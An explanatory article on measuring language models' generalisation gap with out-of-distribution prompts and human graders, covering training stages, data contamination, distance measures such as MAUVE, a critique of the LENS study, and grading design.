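# Testing the robustness of language models with out-of-distribution prompts and human graders

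## What the test is and what it is meant to show

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Its developers train it on a very large collection of texts, and it usually does best on requests that resemble those texts, but users make other kinds of requests too. A robustness test with human graders measures how much the quality of the model's answers drops on unfamiliar requests. Testers give the model both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompts, people grade the answers, and the testers compare the average grades for the two kinds.

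The result is useful mainly for predicting how a model will perform in use. Someone who wants to use a model in a hospital or a law office cannot foresee every request it will receive, and a high average score on familiar prompts is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on new data, likewise notes that good results on familiar data have often been a poor guide to harder kinds of generalisation.

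### Training stages

Training starts with pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of text, and at every position it computes a probability for each token that might come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. As Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain, the probability of a whole passage Y after a context X is then a product over its tokens:

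P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the tokens which really came next get a higher probability.

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three fine-tuning steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would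 prefer. Third, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushed GPT-3 towards answers with high scores.

Recent models go through more stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data anyone can inspect. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that prepared the models for long documents. The developers then fine-tuned the models on example answers, on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and by reinforcement learning. Web text was the largest pool of pretraining data, but web pages supplied little more than a quarter of the midtraining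 tokens, while maths and computer code supplied about a fifth each.

How often a text occurs matters too. In one example of their method for the pretraining data, Ettinger and colleagues discard the lowest-quality 40 per cent of the web text and repeat the best 5 per cent seven times. Each stage of training has its own training distribution, which consists of the range and relative frequency of the texts used at that stage.

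### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a training stage if prompts of its kind are rare or absent in that stage's data, and in-distribution if they are well represented there. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a prompt x as OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold τₖ. Somebody has to choose the threshold, so the line between in-distribution and OOD is partly a convention.

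The training stage matters because it affects what a failure means. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be in-distribution for pretraining but out-of-distribution (OOD) for instruction fine-tuning. If the model answers badly, it has failed to follow the instruction rather than lacked the knowledge, and that calls for a different fix. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides a real example. Its developers left maths and competitive programming out of the human-preference stage because automatic checks in later stages gave a more reliable signal for those subjects. In an early experiment, including maths prompts in the preference stage had lowered the model's score on AIME25, a set of competition problems, by 2 per cent. A maths problem is therefore OOD for that model's preference stage but in-distribution for its later maths stage.

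Outsiders cannot check whether prompts are unfamiliar to many commercial models, because the developers do not publish the pretraining data. Testers therefore tend to assume that they are. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls this "assumed shift". Among the 619 experiments it covers, the practice became more common in the years before 2022, chiefly where researchers tested a pretrained model directly. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats even the definition of the shift as an open problem, since pretraining may already have included the test material.

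One way to be more certain that a prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD) is to train a small model on a known corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain almost no spelling mistakes. A story with typos is almost certainly OOD for a model trained only on that corpus. Testers cannot be that certain about a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, so they have to rely on measures of how far one set of prompts is from another.

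Robustness is how well a model keeps up the quality of its answers when the prompts change in kind. Researchers often use the word more broadly. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count factual accuracy, safety and fairness under changing conditions as part of it. For a graded test the narrower sense is enough, and it yields a single number:

generalisation gap = average grade on in-distribution prompts − average grade on OOD prompts

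A small gap means only that a model's grades are similar on both sets of prompts. A bad model that earns 2 points out of 5 on each set has a gap of zero.

Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if the prompts change and the standard for a good answer does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between the two sets, while the relation of outputs to inputs, p(y | x), stays the same. The standard can change unnoticed. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In a human-graded test, the graders set the standard, so if they are stricter with odd requests than with ordinary ones, part of the gap comes from their grading.

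### Adversarial prompts and rewordings

A tester picks an out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt because it is an unfamiliar kind of request, without knowing whether the model will handle it. An attacker builds an adversarial prompt to make the model fail, often by trying many variants and keeping those that work. If a model fails on 80 of 100 adversarial prompts, that rate reflects the attacker's skill as well as the model's weakness, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would run into trouble. An average over OOD prompts estimates how well the model performs on a kind of request that people may well send.

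Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial and OOD robustness in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. Their adversarial material included garbled instructions such as "Clasify th3 3motion of th1s s3nt3nc3", and their OOD material was 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and 100 medical cases. They applied two methods for improving robustness, one designed for attacks and one for OOD inputs, and checked whether scores on the two kinds of material were correlated. They found no clear correlation for Llama-2-7b, a negative one for the larger Llama-2-13b, and a positive one for Mixtral. I wouldn't rely on this pattern, because the models are old, the samples are small, and Yang and colleagues assumed without checking that the reviews and cases were OOD. It does give some reason not to use a test with attacks as a substitute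 for a test with unfamiliar prompts.

A rewording changes only the phrasing of a prompt and keeps its task and meaning, as when "classify the emotion of this sentence" becomes "classify the sentiment of this sentence". A model that answers the two versions differently is sensitive to phrasing, which Kumar and Mishra list separately from weakness on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The categories overlap, however. Yang and colleagues give the emotion and sentiment pair as an example from an adversarial test set, and *At the Edge of Understanding* treats jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, as a form of OOD input. A test report is therefore easier to interpret if it explains how the testers obtained their prompts.

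### Why the answers need graders

Many tests of language models need no human judgement once someone has written the answer key. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, a sum has one right total, and a computer program either passes its checks or fails. A script compares the model's output with the key and calculates the fraction of correct answers. Chang and colleagues name GLUE, a fixed collection of language tasks, as a common test set of this kind.

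Much of what people ask language models to do has no single correct answer. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort, 45.6 per cent asked the model to generate text and 11.2 per cent asked for brainstorming, while 3.5 per cent asked for classification. One example prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and comes home. Thousands of different stories would meet that request, too many for an answer key to list. A script that compared the output word by word with one approved story would mark down a better story for being different.

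Someone has to read the answers. A human grader may score each one against a rubric (a written list of criteria) or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise comparison). Some researchers use a model as the judge instead. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GPT-4 graded answers to questions that the researchers treated as out-of-distribution.

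Grades need to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistent they are between graders, or for one grader on two occasions. (Kumar and Mishra use the word differently, for the steadiness of a model's outputs.) Validity is whether the grades measure what they are meant to measure, such as correctness. For example, three graders without medical training may all give full marks to a well-written answer that recommends the wrong dose, in which case their grades are reliable but not a valid measure of correctness.

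Grading open-ended answers in this way owes much to work on fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 used human judgements to train models to continue texts in a given style or summarise them. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of instructions in 2022, and their graders compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Most of these prompts were familiar kinds of request from new customers. Ouyang and colleagues tested the model only informally on requests that were very rare in the fine-tuning data, such as questions about code or instructions in other languages. Models now write pages of medical, legal or scientific argument, which a lay contractor can hardly check, so testers have increasingly turned to physicians, lawyers and scientists as graders.

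### A small test from start to finish

Suppose a firm has fine-tuned a model to answer letters about household bills and wants to know how it would handle letters about farm tenancies. A search of the fine-tuning examples finds none about farm tenancies, so such letters are out-of-distribution for that stage. The testers collect 100 letters about bills that were not in the model's training data and 100 letters about farm tenancies. The model writes one answer to each. The testers shuffle the 200 answers and give them to three graders, who work separately and score every answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric covering correctness, completeness and clarity.

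There are 600 grades in total. An answer with grades of 4, 5 and 3 has an average of 4.0. If the 300 grades for the letters about bills add up to 1,260 and the 300 for the farm letters add up to 1,080, the averages are 4.2 and 3.6, and the generalisation gap is 0.6 points.

One problem with this result is that the farm letters may be less unfamiliar to the model than they seem. The testers searched only the fine-tuning examples, and the pretraining data may well have included plenty of tenancy law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the test resembles its pretraining data. This may not matter to the firm if it only cares about farm letters, but it should not conclude that the model handles unfamiliar requests in general.

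The model may also score lower on farm tenancies because the subject is harder. If a competent human adviser would also score 4.2 on bills and 3.6 on farms, the 0.6 gap is due to the subject rather than the model. Having advisers answer the same 200 letters, and grading their answers alongside the model's, would settle this but would be expensive.

The graders may also know a good deal about bills and nothing about farms. Wang and colleagues note that models often make fluent, confident errors when they lack knowledge. A grader who cannot spot these errors will tend to reward the fluency. If the farm answers received 3.6 but deserved 3.0, the true gap would be twice the measured one. Agreement among the three graders would not rule this out, because they would all lack the same knowledge.

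The average also depends partly on chance. It would change somewhat with another hundred letters or a second run of the model, since models usually choose their words partly at random. The same average loss could also mean that every farm answer is slightly worse, or that thirty of them lose two points each while the other seventy are as good as ever. A firm that sends these answers to customers would want to know which.

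Even a sound test becomes less informative with use, because developers who know the prompts and rubric can train towards them, and published prompts can end up in the next model's pretraining data. Yu and colleagues describe this risk for ObjectNet, a set of new photographs taken so that no existing model could have trained on them. Later datasets may still include those photographs.

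## Choosing prompts that lie outside the training data

Developers' secrecy about pretraining data is the main obstacle to choosing out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored the main developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly scored companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

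It can still be reasonable to assume that a prompt is OOD, and testers have some ways to check. But a report that calls its prompts OOD without explaining how the testers know deserves some suspicion.

### What open training data can establish

If a model's training data is public, a tester can search it for the prompt or something close to it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates" of questions from four benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Semantic duplicates are training texts that pose the same problem in other words or supply the idea that solves it.

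The search covered a 1 per cent random sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program turned each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked out the training texts whose embeddings lay closest to that of each test question. For the two programming benchmarks, a language model then classified these texts as duplicates or non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues compared its classifications with 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at most 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates but missed 30 per cent of one kind of duplicate, so the true numbers of duplicates are probably higher than they report.

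Even so, they found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing. They also found at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo developers have since fixed that error.

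Duplicates also made other questions in the same benchmark easier. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Fine-tuning on texts that were merely similar to MuSR questions barely changed accuracy. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in duplicates at 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, and accuracy still rose by 10 to 11 points on the questions that had no duplicates in the training data. So whether a question is OOD depends on whether the training data contains questions of its kind, not on whether it contains the question itself.

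Searching a random sample of the pretraining data can show that a kind of text is rare, but not that it is absent. If it occurs 100 times in the full data, a 1 per cent sample has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing every instance. Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like a MuSR problem in their sample of Olmo's pretraining data, so such problems are rare enough there to count as OOD, even if some exist. The finding doesn't carry over to a commercial model with a different and perhaps much larger body of data.

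### What a cutoff date guarantees

Developers who keep their training data secret often still give a cutoff date, after which no text was added. A model cannot have read about an event after that date, provided that the date covers every training stage (fine-tuning data is often newer than pretraining data) and the model cannot search the web during the test.

A model's reported cutoff date is much less informative about the period before it than about the period after. *Dated Data* (2024) compared reported cutoffs with "effective" ones. The effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia is the date of the version that most closely matches what the model learned. The two dates often differed by a lot, for two reasons. New collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a good deal of old text, and developers' programs for removing repeated documents had missed many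 near-copies, including older versions of the same page.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cutoff from the point at which its answers about dated events get worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, that point was September 2023, while the declared cutoff was July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Testers should therefore not rely on a model's own statement of its cutoff.

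If a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its declared cutoff, the in-distribution half of a test becomes less reliable. For example, if a tester drew "familiar" questions for GPT-OSS-120B from events in the spring of 2024, the model would have learnt little about those events. Its average score on these questions would drop, and the measured generalisation gap would be too small. The OOD half is unaffected, because events after the declared cutoff are still new to the model.

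A prompt can also involve a new fact without being a new kind of request. A question about last month's election requires a fact that the model lacks, but its wording may match thousands of questions about earlier elections. If the tester pastes a news report into the prompt and asks for a summary, the model doesn't need to know the fact already, and the prompt is in-distribution in almost every respect except its date.

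### Ways of obtaining unfamiliar prompts

The most obvious method is to change the subject or the type of text, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested general-purpose models on product reviews and medical cases. This method has the same weaknesses as the farm-tenancy letters. Pretraining may have covered the new subject, and the new subject may simply be harder.

A second method keeps the subject and changes the style. The best-known early example is *DecodingTrust* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a broad examination of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started with 872 sentences from film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative, and used programs to rewrite them with spelling mistakes, as tweets, or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the original sentences to 83 per cent on the more heavily altered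 biblical versions, and GPT-3.5's from 89 to 63 per cent. On tweets, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points. The smaller drop fits the assumption that a model has seen more tweets than scripture, although nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

The rewriting sometimes changed the meaning too. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the same set in which a film described as "a refreshingly serious look at young women" becomes, in mock Shakespeare, "a soberly sad look on young women". The answer key keeps the original sentence's label, so a model that calls the new version negative loses a point, though many human readers would agree with it. Some of the measured drop therefore comes from faulty rewriting, though it is unclear how much. A human-graded test can avoid this by having someone read each altered prompt before the model gets it.

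Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried a third method, asking multiple-choice questions about news from after the cutoff. They used 855 questions from 2020 and 263 from January to March 2023, and assumed that OpenAI had not trained the models on news from 2023. GPT-4 answered 77 per cent of the 2020 questions correctly but only 20 per cent of the 2023 ones, while GPT-3.5 fell from 73 to 44 per cent. GPT-4 scored lower on the 2023 questions because it declined to answer 73 per cent of them, against 36 per cent for GPT-3.5. Among the 2023 questions that each model answered, GPT-4 was right 74 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 69 per cent, so GPT-3.5's smaller overall drop does not by itself show that it is more robust.

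Which model did better depends on how graders score "I don't know", so testers have to settle that in the rubric before grading starts. Wang, Chen and colleagues also noticed that the models could infer some answers without having the news in their training data. A question about a later event is a poor test if a model can answer it with a sensible guess.

The results of these tests are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the test material is still in use. In 2025, Deniz and colleagues used the restyled sentences as the only OOD test on a platform that evaluated more than 50 models. No single test has replaced *DecodingTrust*. Newer tests such as *LLMLagBench* cover time-sensitive knowledge, while researchers testing unfamiliar requests have moved from artificial restyling towards real users' prompts and newly written instructions.

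Real prompts from new users or regions are a fourth source. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared groups of users of a free chatbot. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, while light users asked about a wider range of things. Requests also grew longer and more detailed over the months. For example, an early user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", and a later one gave elaborate rules for writing prompts for an image generator. These prompts are useful because people really sent them, but different groups of users may ask for much the same things, so a test labelled "new users" may contain mostly familiar requests.

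The fifth method adds an unusual constraint to an ordinary request. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions exactly, uses 25 types of constraint, and developers have trained on them heavily. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new types and attached them to 300 unpublished user prompts. One of them requires two statements for every question in the answer. People checked that each constraint made sense with its prompt. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 28.9 per cent on the new test, called IFBench, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed below 50 per cent. (Collins and colleagues had used a similar idea in an early human-graded test, with prompts that banned particular nouns.)

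Some of that drop reflects difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately looked for hard constraints. Many of the constraints are also contrived. Few people want a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, and a model can satisfy that rule with a useless recipe. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu to follow constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Human graders still have to judge the quality of answers that a script has found to satisfy the constraints.

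Constraints also lose their novelty. Pyatkin and colleagues published 29 training constraints that differ from those in the test, and *LIFT* (2026) notes that training on them reuses the checking programs as rewards. After enough of this training, odd constraints as a class will still become in-distribution for the reinforcement-learning stage.

Finally, testers can ask experts to write new questions and keep them unpublished, or use research questions whose answers have not yet been published. For example, a tax lawyer might write a question about an arrangement she came across at work last month. The training data then can't contain a word-for-word copy of the question, and the expert can say what a good answer would contain. But the training data may still contain semantic duplicates, since it includes textbooks and old cases that experts draw on. Experts are also expensive, so these question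 sets tend to be small.

The mix of prompts affects a model's average score. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, imagine a test of 12 prompts, of which 7 are about maths and the rest about code and writing. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on maths and 50 per cent on each of the other two subjects. Its average is 73 per cent if every prompt has equal weight and 63 per cent if every subject does. On four real benchmarks, Ailem and colleagues found that reasonable changes in the weights moved scores by up to 10 per cent and a model by up to 5 places in a ranking of 14. If the in-distribution and OOD sets have different mixes of tasks, that difference can create or hide a generalisation gap.

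### Measuring the distance between two sets of prompts

A tester can estimate how far a set of test prompts lies from a set of training prompts, instead of only labelling prompts familiar or unfamiliar. This requires at least a sample of the data from the relevant training stage, so it works best for fine-tuning data that the tester has.

The simplest measure is **n-gram overlap**, the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in one set of texts that also occur in the other. For example, "Write a short story" and "write a short poem" share the three-word run "write a short". BLEU, a score from machine translation, combines the shares for runs of one to four words and adds a penalty for texts that are too short.

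Checks for overlapping text miss prompts that reword training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, which looks for shared runs of 13 words, on the semantic duplicates they had found. It caught 6.1 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 per cent of the MBPP ones. Overlap checks can also wrongly flag a prompt as a duplicate when it shares a long template with a training example but asks for something quite different.

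**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. It can't be less than 1, because no probability is greater than 1. To measure a shift, the tester fine-tunes a model on the training prompts and calculates its perplexity on the new ones.

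A rare surname or a few typos can raise the perplexity of an ordinary request, while an unusual task in plain English may barely raise it. Perplexity also reflects all stages of the model's training, so it cannot isolate a shift that concerns only fine-tuning.

**Embedding similarity** compares meaning. The usual formula is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

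The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used semantic similarity to grade how unfamiliar a text was. They took reading passages that people had edited over the years and measured how close each version was to the Wikipedia text in a model's pretraining data. They could do this for eight models whose training data is public. Reading comprehension fell as the passages moved away from the pretraining text.

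High similarity may mean only that two texts share a topic. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, 60 to 85 per cent of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, but at lower similarities the share fell to almost zero. The result also depends on which model produces the embeddings. Seegmiller and Preum calculated how typical later prompts were of earlier ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no shift. The average was 0.496, almost no shift, with embeddings from Llama 3 8B, but 0.405 with those from Qwen2.5-14B.

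**MAUVE** compares whole sets of texts instead of single pairs. It sorts the embeddings of both sets into clusters and counts what share of each set falls into each cluster. Suppose there are only two clusters, code and letters. The training prompts P divide 80 to 20 between them and the test prompts Q divide 50 to 50. MAUVE forms mixtures of the two,

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1,

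and calculates how far P and Q each are from every mixture. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over clusters of P × log(P/R), and likewise for Q. For the equal mixture, 65 to 35, it is 0.054 for P and 0.047 for Q. The pairs of distances for all values of λ trace a curve, and the area under it, after rescaling, gives a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the sets have nearly the same mix of prompts, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap.

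MAUVE doesn't show which prompts changed or whether the new ones are harder. An unusual request that is assigned to an existing cluster doesn't affect the score. A given score also has no fixed meaning, so a tester should first calculate MAUVE for two random halves of the same data and use the result as the baseline.

### Real prompts split by time, user and place

Seegmiller and Preum's method, LENS, applies these measures to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between the public and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. LENS is the largest attempt so far to measure the effect of natural changes in prompts, and its striking results need careful interpretation.

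They kept 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and first answer from each. They then divided the prompts in three ways. The first division was by time, into 12 equal periods they called months. The second was by user, counting each internet address as one user, into eight groups based on when the user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The third was by place, into nine cities or regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

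Each comparison used two models, for example one trained on prompts from Tokyo and an "oracle" trained on prompts from California. Both answered the same 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o picked the better answer to each or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the Tokyo model lost. To test changes over time, the first model was trained on prompts up to some month and the oracle on prompts up to and including the month of the test.

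There were 192 such settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models, and collected 57,600 comparisons.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
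| Place | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Random | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

All three splits show a real change in prompts, since their MAUVE scores are well below the 0.96 for random samples. The overall "73% average loss" that Seegmiller and Preum report is the share of comparisons lost, not a measure of how much worse the answers became. It isn't a generalisation gap either, because it compares two models on the same prompts. An advantage of this design is that a harder subject is equally hard for both models.

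Time has a modest effect. Excluding ties, the oracle won 54 per cent of the comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two models were equally good. Its advantage grew somewhat with delay. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53 per cent of its comparisons on month 7 and won 30 per cent, so the oracle won 64 per cent excluding ties. WildChat's answers come from several OpenAI models, so the later training data may also have contained better answers.

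Perplexity showed hardly any of these differences. It averaged 0.0086 for random samples, 0.0100 for time, 0.0186 for place and 0.0075 for user groups, which was lower than for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had been pretrained on so much text that they could predict every group's prompts well. That is plausible, because one pass over 5,000 or 10,000 examples changes a pretrained model only a little, and a request that is rare in the fine-tuning data may be common on the web. However, perplexity can't be less than 1 under the formula that Seegmiller and Preum give, so they must have rescaled it, inverted it or miscalculated it.

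### Whether the change in prompts explains the losses

One model lost 87 per cent of its comparisons with the other and won 2 per cent, a very large gap for two models that started out identical and then trained on English prompts to the same chatbot. The distance between the prompts doesn't explain the gap. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, with a MAUVE of 0.61 against 0.54, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average between months, and the Tokyo model still lost 77 per cent of its comparisons on Californian prompts.

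Part of the difference comes from how the oracles were trained. The oracle for month 5 trained on a random sample from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its examples came from the month of the test, and many came from the same months as its opponent's training examples. The oracle for a user group trained entirely on that group. One would therefore expect the user-group oracle to have a bigger advantage, but hardly a win rate of 98 per cent in the decided cases.

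The amount of training data is not the cause, since the two models in each comparison had the same number of examples (10,000 each for time and user groups, 5,000 each for places). Answer length is a more plausible cause. GPT-4o was told to ignore it, but Seegmiller and Preum don't report checking that it did. If one group's data had taught a model to write longer answers and GPT-4o preferred them, that model should have won on other groups' prompts as well as its own. But Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions, and the model from outside the group almost never won. A general advantage in length or quality can't produce that pattern, because the cause has to favour the oracle whichever group the prompts come from.

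If the oracle's answer always came first and GPT-4o leaned towards the first answer, the order could have skewed the result in the oracle's favour. Seegmiller and Preum don't report swapping the order. But the same bias should have appeared in the comparisons by time, where the result was close, unless they ordered the answers differently there.

Language may have contributed to the differences between locations. The prompts were supposed to be in English, but one of the examples from Paris is in French. A model trained on prompts from Massachusetts might well answer that prompt in the wrong language. Language can't explain much of the result for user groups, because they were not divided by country.

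Another possibility is that an oracle trained on an OpenAI model's answer to a near-copy of a test prompt. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts and kept the oracle's training data separate from the test prompts, but prompts from a heavy user's template differ by only a few words. If near-copies were the main cause, the loss rate should be much higher for heavy users' prompts than for light users'. It varied little across the settings, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

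None of these explanations is sufficient alone, and the procedure may contain a mistake. Outsiders could not easily look for one, because in May 2026 the public repository, Seegmiller and Preum's *pkseeg/lens* (2026), held only a short description and the words "Code TBD". No human graded any of the answers as a check on GPT-4o.

Two fairly inexpensive checks would help. The first is a control in which both models train on separate random samples of WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum measured distances between 72 pairs of random samples but report no loss rates for them. If one model in such a pair also won nearly every time, the procedure would be at fault. The second check is to have human graders judge a few hundred of the answer pairs from the user groups, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which answer. Until someone runs these checks, the result for time is small but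 believable, while the figures of 87 and 88 per cent are too doubtful to use as estimates of what happens when new people start using a model.

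## Collecting the answers and having people grade them

Testers have to collect the model's answers and have people grade them in the same way for both familiar and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), prompts, because any difference in treatment would affect the generalisation gap. For instance, if a newer version of the model answered the OOD prompts, the gap would partly reflect the change of version.

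### Generating the answers

Testers first fix the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, and any standing instructions that accompany the prompts. A product name such as ChatGPT doesn't identify the version, since a company can replace the model behind it without changing the name. These details can affect the results a good deal. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) added general instructions for GPT-5 to check its work for errors and inspect the layout of its files, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

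The sampling settings control how the model picks each token from the probabilities it has computed. *LIMA* (2023), an early study of a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, used a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. A temperature τ changes the probability pᵢ of each token to

pᵢ^(1/τ) / (p₁^(1/τ) + p₂^(1/τ) + …)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7 these become about 69, 26 and 5 per cent. The nucleus threshold then keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches at least 90 per cent. This removes the third token, so the model picks the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. Higher settings give more varied answers, so testers should use the same settings for both sets of prompts and report them.

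One answer per prompt, as in *LIMA*, is enough to estimate an average over many prompts, but testers can't tell from it whether the model always fails a given prompt or fails it half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues drew three answers per prompt, either for a reason like this or simply for precision, but extra answers take longer to grade. If testers can grade only 300 answers, 300 prompts with one answer each will usually give a better average than 100 prompts with three, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Picking the best of several answers before grading is fair only if the answers that the model's users get would be picked the same way.

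### Hiding the source and mixing the order

Graders who know which company's model wrote an answer may let their opinion of the company affect the grade. Testers therefore remove names from the answers and files, but the writing can still reveal the model. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the filenames but did not change the style or content, and they warn that graders could have guessed some sources. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks, went further by using software to extract the content of every file in a common form and by showing each side's work first and second equally often. Its judge was a language model, but the same precautions would work with people.

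When testers are studying only one model, they don't need to hide which model wrote each answer. Graders will notice that some prompts are odd, but they needn't know which ones the testers have labelled OOD or that the testers expect worse answers to them.

The two sets of prompts should also be mixed together, because graders get tired and their standards shift. If a grader read all the letters about household bills in the morning and all those about farm tenancies in the afternoon, her fatigue would affect the measured gap between the two sets. A random order for each grader usually solves this. A stricter method is the Latin square, in which every item appears equally often in every position. With three answers, one grader would see them in the order ABC, another BCA and another CAB.

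### What each grading format can show

A **numerical scale** gives the generalisation gap directly, in points. Ouyang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 for overall quality. Averaging such grades assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, and graders may not use the scale that way. As in the farm-tenancy example, an average drop also doesn't show whether any answers became unusable.

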